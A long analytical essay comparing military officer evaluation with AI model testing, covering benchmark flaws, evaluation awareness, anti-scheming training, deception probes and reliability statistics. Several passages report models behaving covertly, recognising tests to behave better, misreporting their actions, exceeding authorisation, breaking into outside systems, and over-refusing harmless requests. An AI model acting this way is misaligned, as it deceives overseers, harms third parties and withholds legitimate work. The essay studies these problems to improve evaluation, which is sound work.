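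A company or an army should look at the score for the set-up it will run. An officer keeps his memory when he moves to a new headquarters, but a model's memory depends on the software around it, so a customer who builds a different harness may get a much weaker agent than the one the developer tested. Even with the right harness, this benchmark would not test ordinary work. ARC Prize points out that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

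### Flawed problems and leaked answers

Coding benchmarks come from real software, but their problems can be faulty. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In one case the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used another name failed. Other tests checked for functions that nobody had asked for.

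That comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent, and no one had yet looked closely at the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI had been confident that only 5 to 10 per cent were flawed. If those 82 problems were practically impossible to solve fairly, an agent could hardly score above 84 per cent without cheating, however good it was, and the best models had reached 80.9 per cent.

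Some of that score may have come from memory, since the problems and their solutions are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because faulty tests lower a score while leaked answers raise it, nobody can correct the score by a fixed amount.

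In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and researchers labelled 27.4 per cent of the problems as broken, and human engineers labelled 34.1 per cent. The reviewers examined only problems that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed some broken ones.

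These figures imply that models were passing broken problems. An agent that solved every sound problem and no broken one would score between 66 and 73 per cent, depending on whose count of broken problems is right, so a score of 80.3 per cent includes at least 8 points, and perhaps 14, from problems that OpenAI considers broken. Some of those problems had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass.

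### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

A benchmark free of such faults may still measure something other than its stated subject. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. If benchmarks measured their stated subjects, models' rankings should agree more closely between two benchmarks on the same subject than between two on different subjects, but for most capabilities they didn't. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did (weights of 0.275 and 0.138).

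The clearest example is a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues did not account for a general ability that might raise all of a model's scores, so the overlap between capability tests may reflect such an ability. A single factor also explained most of the variation in supervisors' ratings of American lieutenants and captains, and its cause is similarly uncertain. Whatever the cause of the overlap, a high score for "reasoning" is better evidence that a model is generally strong than that it has the particular skill a job requires.

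Many benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About half presented any such evidence, fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare results. Many of these benchmarks are now out of date, and coding tests based on real problems are more realistic than most of them, but the practice of reporting a percentage without an estimate of uncertainty continues.

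### When experts judge the work

METR (2026) is the closest thing to a validity study for coding agents. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 repairs that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems in three projects. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know which repairs came from AI. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human repairs, so METR scaled the agents' results to that figure.

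After this adjustment, the share of problems that agents solved to the maintainers' satisfaction was still about 24 percentage points below their automatic test score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the software.

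The agents had one attempt each, without the feedback a human programmer would get, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model tested dates from September 2025. METR also says it has only weak evidence of slower improvement on the maintainers' standard. Five models are too few to calculate a useful correlation between benchmark scores and the maintainers' verdicts.

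In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues studied longer and less defined work. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' versions as they would a conference submission, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

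The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the collaborators the researchers had surveyed beforehand. The agents had more trouble deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours on the basis of small tests, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added qualifications instead of changing the research. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness had similar faults.

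The agents noticed many of the faults in their work but, unlike an officer following mission command, did not change course. A benchmark with a fixed goal and automatic scoring would probably miss this weakness. But the evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers had already chosen their own answers to the questions and knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the method with newer models.

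### The Air Force's planning trial

In September 2025, at an experiment in Las Vegas called DASH-3, the US Air Force compared several AI tools with American, Canadian and British military planners. Both groups proposed courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. The planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97 per cent, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account.

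The comparison sets the best of several tools against the planners as a group. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave further qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97 per cent figure had put all the data into a standard form and translated the written briefings so that its software could use them. The planners worked under deliberate time pressure with unclassified imitations of their usual networks, on problems outside their normal training. One was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. The tools performed only one of the 13 steps needed to produce an executable plan, and none was ready for operational use. The organisers simulated the weather by hand.

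Some of these conditions were fair to both sides. Officers in war do face unfamiliar problems under pressure. The best tools also had a real advantage in retaining every detail of the twenty or so pages of briefing material, parts of which the planners often forgot. The prepared data is a more serious problem, because no vendor will have time to organize information on an enemy's movements into spreadsheets.

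The results of an earlier round, DASH-2, also depended on details. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the tools made plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans would not have worked. Air University, the Air Force's education centre, reported that the tools were as accurate as people, and that changing a single algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. A participant in DASH-3 called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions". An article in War on the Rocks adds that experienced planners still had to find the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. The next useful trial would therefore compare planners with and without the tools, on real networks and uncleaned data.

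### What a test can do that a career cannot

Testers can rerun a model and change one detail at a time. This let OpenAI see how often o3 solved the same problem in 64 attempts, and let ARC Prize measure how much a change of memory affected performance. An army cannot rerun the Tunisia campaign to find out how Fredendall would have done with a different staff.

Testers can also put an AI agent in situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to create for people. OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident presents a new model with the temptation that an earlier one gave in to. The Israeli army could not test Gonen in the conditions of the first week of October 1973 before giving him Southern Command. But Astra's perfect result covers only one kind of situation, and its value depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test and whether the model recognised it as a test.

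Test records are also easier to audit than officers' evaluations. OpenAI's reviewers could reread each coding problem's instructions and attempted repairs and find that the tests were wrong. A board member cannot revisit a captain's field exercise from ten years earlier to check whether the rater judged it fairly.

Tests also help buyers to choose between models. METR's maintainer study recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence. To decide how much latitude to give an agent, an organisation could add its own test, similar to the one Kirgis and colleagues used. An army could take planning problems from past exercises whose results it has never published, give them to agents in the harness it intends to use, and ask the officers who solved the problems to grade the agents' plans. It would need many such problems, and days of those officers' time for each model it considered.

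## Can tests show judgement and character?

Tests can reveal bad conduct clearly enough to stop a release, as OpenAI's did in September 2026 with its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. Officers also know that their superiors are rating them, but they have to keep up a good impression for years, in front of many people who do not rate them.

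### What people can do and what they do

The distinction between maximum and typical performance comes from the psychologist Lee Cronbach. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes his example of an employee's courtesy. An employer needs to know whether she stays courteous in her daily work, when she is no longer on her best behaviour.

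Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli tested the idea on supermarket cashiers in 1988. They timed cashiers ringing up a standard load of groceries as quickly and accurately as possible, then compared the results with the tills' electronic records of ordinary shifts. Speed in the timed trial correlated with everyday speed at only about 0.3 among experienced cashiers, and less among new ones. In later studies of many kinds of work, the correlation averages about 0.4. At a correlation of 0.42, about 64 of every 100 people in the top half when they try their hardest are also in the top half on ordinary days.

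Sackett and colleagues attribute the gap to motivation. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, list three conditions that produce maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only briefly. Nearly everyone then tries hard, so differences in results mostly reflect ability. On ordinary days people also differ in whether they attend to the job, how hard they work and how long they persist.

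Klehe and Anderson checked this explanation with 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer equipment on two retailers' websites. The task was deliberately tedious, and eight of the original 150 volunteers gave up their reward and left early. The students worked harder when the conditions called for maximum performance. Under those conditions, their knowledge and skill predicted results better, while the direction and level of their effort predicted them less well.

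In their own study, Klehe and Latham asked 167 business students to rate one another's teamwork over a term and over five days of maximum performance. Ability predicted teamwork both times. Motivation, measured by interviewing 79 of the students about past decisions and future intentions, predicted only teamwork over the term. This may partly explain why Kahneman's interviewers did better once they had to ask Israeli recruits factual questions about their past lives.

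Ployhart, Lim and Chan compared how Singaporean military recruits led others in an assessment centre with how they led from day to day. Openness to experience, a personality trait, was linked to inspiring leadership in the assessment centre but not in ordinary service. A board that judged recruits only on the exercises would have favoured a trait that made little difference afterwards. However, the two settings differed in more than the recruits' motivation, so motivation alone may not explain the result. Sackett himself concluded in 2007 that hardly anyone had measured the gap properly. A fair comparison needs the same task, at about the same time, with equally reliable measures of both kinds of performance, and field studies rarely meet all these conditions.

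If the gap is real, it limits every short selection test. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, point out that applicants take selection tests under conditions that bring out maximum performance, while supervisors judge them on months of ordinary work. They think this mismatch may partly explain why selection procedures seldom correlate with later performance above about 0.5.

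### How hard it is to pretend for sixteen years

Officers are observed on ordinary days too, and most presumably try to do well in front of the boss who rates them. A career therefore meets two of the three conditions for maximum performance much of the time, but sixteen years is too long to meet the third, which is that the effort be brief.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an officer who only pretends to be fair and honest has a 2 per cent chance each month of a lapse that ends up on file. About 78 in 100 such officers would get through a year without one, but only 2 in 100 would get through sixteen years. This is the best argument for treating a long record as evidence of character, but it depends on the lapses reaching the file. If lieutenants see the lapses but only one in ten comes to a superior's attention, the monthly chance falls to 0.2 per cent and 68 in 100 pretenders get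 through all sixteen years. A long record that includes only what superiors notice can therefore miss most pretenders.

According to the Modern War Institute's article, feedback from peers and subordinates revealed more about character than any other part of the Army's discontinued assessment. Klehe and Latham used fellow students as raters because peers have many chances to observe each other.

Officers who behave well for twenty years only because of the ratings still meet the army's needs, as long as the ratings matter to them. The army can no longer count on that behavior when they command far from any superior, or have risen so high that few people remain to rate them. General Hamilton had risen on his record to the top of the Army's Materiel Command before his interference in a battalion selection came to light.

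People also change even when they aren't pretending. Cascio and Aguinis describe a study of sewing machine operators who did routine work in a stable workplace. The more time passed between two measurements of their performance, the less the results agreed. An officer's record from ten years ago is therefore less useful than last year's, even if every rater was right at the time.

### When a model recognises a test

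The distinction between maximum and typical performance applies only partly to models, because a model doesn't get bored during a long test. Two of the three conditions still matter. The instructions a model receives affect how it carries out a task, and signs that it is being evaluated may too. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

A model can recognize a test from simple signs. Invented companies have tidy files and few employees, and an email that reveals a secret tends to arrive just when the model could misuse it. Developers also train models on internet text, which includes descriptions of how researchers test AI. Researchers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may include a remark that the situation looks artificial. But a model can also respond to such signs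 without mentioning them, so counts of these remarks probably underestimate how often models recognize tests.

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, they counted covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule, withholds relevant information or deliberately does badly on a task. They trained two OpenAI models to read and apply written principles against such conduct before acting, then tested them in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

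This result is less impressive than it first appears. The researchers could not rule out that covert actions fell partly because the models suspected they were being tested. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers changed the reasoning to mention a test more often, covert actions became rarer, and when they removed such remarks, covert actions became more common.

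A model's rate of misconduct in a set of tests is a·m + (1 − a)·n, where a is the share of tests it recognises as tests, m is its rate of misconduct in those, and n is its rate in the rest. A user wants to know n, or something close to it. If o3 had recognised four tests in five and behaved perfectly in all of them, a measured rate of 0.4 per cent would have meant a rate of 2 per cent in the remaining fifth. Nobody knows what share it actually recognised. More tests with the same giveaway signs would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the overall rate, not of n.

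The difficulty has grown with newer models. Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025 and found that it remarked on being tested in 58 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report published with the model in February 2026, reports that Apollo saw so many such remarks that it gave no formal assessment. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's conduct without substantial further experiments. Army psychologists tell candidates they are being tested, so they have never had to abandon a test because candidates noticed it.

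Good test results still have some value when models show evaluation awareness, because a model may also take real work for a test and so behave well in some of its ordinary use. Testers can encourage this by building tests from tasks that real users have set, so that nothing gives the test away. Armies use the same principle when they test soldiers for drugs on random days, which means soldiers have to stay sober every day. Making an invented situation look real to a model is much harder, however, and more capable models can notice more small inconsistencies.

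Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that mistakes a real computer network for a simulation might do things there that it would not do if it knew the network was real. For the same reason, misconduct in an obvious simulation may overstate how often a model would misbehave elsewhere. This will reassure few people who deploy an agent, since the agent may not always be able to tell a real system from a simulation.

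### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, which promotion boards have never been able to do with officers. As a model processes text, it computes a very large set of numbers called activations. Researchers can record them, look for patterns that go with a particular subject or kind of behaviour, and sometimes strengthen or suppress a pattern to see what changes.

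Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, and suppressed them while testing the model's conduct. Misconduct became more common in some of the tests, which suggests that recognition had been improving the results. By Anthropic's account, the model still behaved about as well as its predecessors or better. The experiment gives a rough idea of how much a good score depends on the model recognising the test, and nothing like it can be done with a lieutenant. But suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so some of the change may have had nothing to do with recognising tests.

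Another method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish a model's internal activations when it answers honestly from those when it answers deceptively. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo tried this on an open model from Meta in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

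Deception may be rare, in which case most of the probe's flags would be wrong. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, then in 10,000 answers the probe would catch nearly all of the ten deceptive ones but also flag about a hundred honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. The flags would help in choosing which answers a person should read, but they would not be enough to condemn a model. A deeper problem is that researchers need known examples of deception to train a probe, and they mostly get them by instructing a model to deceive or placing it in a situation that invites deception. It is uncertain whether unprompted deception produces the same pattern.

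Some soldiers doubt that anyone needs to look inside AI models. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for Air University, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Perry of the US Air Force argues that people are not transparent either. A company commander may swear that he chose a manoeuvre because of the terrain and doctrine when he really acted on an intuition shaped by fatigue and fear. No one has asked an officer which neurons fired before a flanking attack. Perry would rather judge models by their performance, and use records of their inputs and outputs afterwards to find out what went wrong. He also warns that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer, which is a problem for anyone who uses that reasoning to detect evaluation awareness.

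Perry is right that armies trust people whose minds they cannot see into, but they do so after watching them for years. The buyer of a new model is more like a commander who receives a stranger with no record, and has more reason to want to inspect its internal workings. At present, such inspection is best suited to checking whether a test measured what its designers intended. It cannot yet certify that a model is honest.

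### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but in late September it told the Wall Street Journal that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission.

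The model was better than its predecessor in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it completed complex tasks more successfully and was less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

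Under mission command, officers have to strike a similar balance. A lieutenant should not radio for instructions at the first unexpected obstacle, but also should not assume that the commander's intent permits any action. The doctrine relies on officers to report when they depart from the plan, and GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did that badly too. Its unreliable reports may be the more serious fault, since a commander can correct a subordinate who oversteps and admits it.

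An army that judged only results would have promoted this candidate, because it finished more of its tasks. The tests of scope and honesty showed bad conduct that the tests of competence would have rewarded, and they did so before any customer had used the model. Armies, by contrast, have often learned about an officer's bad conduct from the people who suffered it.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing the model, so its decision is more persuasive than a favourable report about its own product. It was also under heavy scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, during earlier training and evaluation. A company under less scrutiny might have accepted the same results. The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI's standard was strict.

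Failing such a test tells a buyer more than passing it does. Suppose that one new model in five has a serious fault of conduct, and that a test wrongly fails one sound model in twenty. The value of the result then depends on how many of the faulty models the test catches:

| Faulty models the test catches | Chance that a model which passes is faulty | Chance that a model which fails is faulty |
|---|---|---|
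| 90% | 3% | 82% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |

If many faulty models recognise the test and behave well in it, the bottom row applies. Passing then lowers the chance of a fault only from 20 to 17 per cent, while failing still raises it to 50. When Apollo refused to assess Claude Opus 4.6, it was in effect saying that it could not tell which row applied.

Developers can also weaken a test by how they respond to a failure. Engadget reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause of the faults, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired results) to encourage the right behaviour. Unless that training changes how the model acts generally, and not only in situations like the tests, the next version will pass and still have the fault. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. Apollo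 and OpenAI did so in 2025, but still could not rule out that the improvement came partly from the models recognising the tests.

### One model, two tests of staying in scope

How a model's conduct is judged can depend heavily on the test, as with GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release. In the test OpenAI built after the break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. By this measure, Astra was much more trustworthy.

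The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, got the opposite ranking, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra on simulated networks, with OpenAI's filters against hacking misuse switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope by tampering with software that others relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

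The two tests set up different temptations, so both results may be correct. Three other explanations could account for part of the reversal. Astra is the stronger hacker, and the institute counted completed attacks, so Sol may have been less able to finish one. A weak model can look well behaved because it lacks the skill to carry out an attack, just as an officer can have a clean record on embezzlement because they have never handled money. The institute also tested an earlier version, and OpenAI may have improved the model's conduct before release. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations like those in the company's own test, which would have raised Astra's score on that test but not necessarily on the institute's.

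Whatever the explanation, a buyer who had seen only OpenAI's result and one who had seen only the institute's would have drawn opposite conclusions about which model to trust. Both would have been wrong to take a score for "staying in scope" as the measure of a general trait. Desai and colleagues found the same weakness in benchmarks of ability.

### Does anyone have a stable character?

Situationist philosophers, of whom Gilbert Harman and John Doris are the best known, think it is a mistake to expect people to have general traits. They argue that when we call people honest or brave, we exaggerate how consistent they are, and that small features of a situation predict conduct better than character does.

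Much of the evidence comes from psychology. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 8,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home and in games. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the average correlation between two such tests was about 0.23. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 trainee ministers across a campus to give a talk, which for some was about the parable of the Good Samaritan. Each passed a man slumped in a doorway on the way. Of those who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but being in a hurry affected whether the students helped far more than any difference the researchers had measured in their religious outlook.

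Doris argues in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people have lasting but narrow dispositions, such as courage in a particular kind of danger, and that these do not add up to courage in general. The careers of wartime commanders such as Gonen fit this description quite well.

Critics reply that a single act is a poor measure. The psychologist Seymour Epstein pointed out that averages over many occasions are far more stable than single observations. Hartshorne and May's figure supports this. If any two of their tests correlate at 0.23, the average of nine tests should correlate with the average of another nine at 9r / (1 + 8r), or about 0.73. So honesty averaged over enough situations does distinguish one child from another. A promotion file read as a whole is an average of this kind.

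Some defenders of character add that people may be consistent in ways an experimenter overlooks, because two situations that look alike from outside can mean different things to the person in them. Others accept that most people lack real virtue and say that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Neither reply helps an army much, because it has to choose from the officers it has and cannot know how each of them will see a situation that has not yet arisen.

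The dispute matters less to an army than it might seem, because the two sides disagree mainly about single acts and global virtues. A commander deciding whether to let a captain run an isolated outpost needs to know how the captain behaves when isolated. The captain's average conduct over sixteen years in garrison would help, but conduct over a few months at another outpost would help more. Situationism is a reason not to read too much into a good general reputation. It also explains part of the purpose of training, since soldiers who practise a situation until the right response is habitual depend less on character when that situation arises.

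Researchers can answer more of this question for a model than for a person, because they can rerun the same version in many situations. They can test whether a version that reports honestly to users is also honest about its own mistakes. If good conduct in one kind of situation predicted good conduct in most others, a moderate number of tests would be enough. The reversal between Astra and Sol suggests that it may not. If it does not, an organisation would have to test a model in each kind of work it plans to delegate, and could not treat a good result in one kind as evidence about any other.

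### Giving a model marks for character

Perry proposes the most explicit scheme for judging a model as an army judges an officer. He treats language models as junior lieutenants, "flawed, capable, and in need of constant evaluation", and assesses them on character, competence and control. He defines character as how well a model's conduct fits military values and objectives. He concedes that it is wrong to think of a model as having character in the traditional sense, but argues that commanders will still need assurance that it works within their ethical limits.

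Perry takes most of his measures from TrustLLM, an existing set of tests, and gives each a weight between 0.8 and 1.5. The weights add up as follows:

| Heading | What the tests cover | Sum of weights | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Ethical judgement, fairness, safety | 13.9 | 52% |
| Competence | Truthfulness, robustness, privacy | 10.4 | 39% |
| Control | Transparency, accountability | 2.6 | 10% |

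Within character, Perry gives the highest weight (1.4) to a test of whether a model reasons correctly about ethical problems, because an adviser on targets has to understand principles such as proportionality. Resistance to toxic language gets only 1.0. He gives safety less weight than a civilian developer might, since many standard tests penalise a model for discussing malware or explosives. Soldiers who defend networks or dispose of bombs need that information, so an agent with good character by a developer's standards can be useless to a bomb disposal team. He also mentions research in which Llama 2, an older model from Meta, refused a significant share of harmless requests. The two measures of control do not exist yet, and Perry recommends that researchers develop them.

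The scheme is valuable because it makes a commander state which faults matter, but its arithmetic is a weak point. If the scores are on a common scale and simply add up, a model that completely failed the test of resistance to misuse would lose about 4 per cent of its total, and could make that up with a slightly higher score for knowledge. Armies do not treat character this way. At Fort Knox, strong evidence of toxic behaviour could be enough for a panel to judge an officer unready for command. Perry himself writes that some flaws are "simply unacceptable", and ruling those out requires a minimum mark on certain tests.

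A larger objection is that most of these tests examine what a model writes about ethics. In one, the model reads short descriptions of conduct and labels each as wrong or not wrong. Models have become good at this. Perry cites a study in which Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the New York Times's ethics columnist. But GPT-6.1 Astra's faults appeared when it had to use tools to finish a task and report what it had done. A lack of the right opinions about honesty did not cause them.

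An agent that answers an ethics question correctly shows maximum performance, as does a cadet who gets full marks in an ethics course. Perry recognises that trust can depend on supervision. He writes that he trusts his dog not to take food from the table while he is in the room, but trusts it less when he is not. His scheme could add tests in which an agent carries out a long task, has a chance to cut a corner, and then reports on its work to someone who appears unable to check it. These tests would work only if the agent did not recognise them as tests, so the scheme would have to record how often the agent recognised them.

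## How many trials does it take to show that failure is rare?

About 30,000 trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. A developer can often run that many. But testing before release cannot establish the far lower failure rates that aircraft software and driverless cars need, and an officer makes too few grave decisions in a career to establish even a moderately low failure rate. Armies that trust officers with such decisions rely mostly on what they already know about people, which may not apply to a model.

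### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each trial independently with the same probability p. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run would be unlikely if p were large, so it is evidence that p is small. By convention, the upper limit on p is the value that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

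After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. The rule helps in interpreting claims of perfect results, such as OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target in the test built after the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI ran that test 100 times, Astra might still go beyond its target in as many as 3 per cent of such situations.

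A single failure makes the requirement much stricter, because the tester must also count the chance of exactly one failure. The equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, and its solution is np ≈ 4.74, or about 47,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars, give the general formula, which leads to these figures:

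| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the total matches the table will pass too many unreliable agents. Good agents can also easily fail the test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 cases.

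Running 30,000 trials costs little if the tasks are short and can be checked automatically. But Kirgis and colleagues allowed each of their research agents $3,000 for use of the model. With that budget, 30,000 runs would cost up to $90 million, and experts would still have to grade them. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is sometimes too high, because an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

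### Software that must almost never fail

The best-known target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in 30 years. The target formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that critical software should also have to meet numerical requirements, and that nobody can show that it does. By the rule of three, demonstrating the airliner target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

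In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

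Developers also repair faults as they find them, and statistical models can project the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted one to records of six programs and found that exposing the last fault that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that often cause failures are found early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In tests of a command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a repaired program needs another long period of testing without failure.

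Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write three programs for the same job and using the majority answer. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli show that testers could not check whether the failures were independent. If shared mistakes made two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, yet the system would fail about 300 times as often as its designers expected.

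Butler and Finelli's calculations leave an exception for systems that rarely make decisions, which matters for AI agents. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so even one flight contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. If a tester could run each case in a tenth of a second, the test that takes a million years for flight control would take 16 days for a system that makes one decision a month. Butler and Finelli thought such systems unusual, and warned that somebody must also determine whether each answer was right. An agent that occasionally faces a grave decision is closer to the monthly system than to flight control, and testers can run many copies of it at once.

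Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The limit was now whether the simulation and the method of marking answers were correct. If an automatic checker misses one failure in five, 30,000 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 8,000. If it misses a whole class of failures, as loose tests did in some coding benchmarks, no number of trials will reveal them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

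### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show they are safe. Their benchmark was American drivers' 2013 record of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
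| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first mileage given for deaths and about 500 years to cover the last. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

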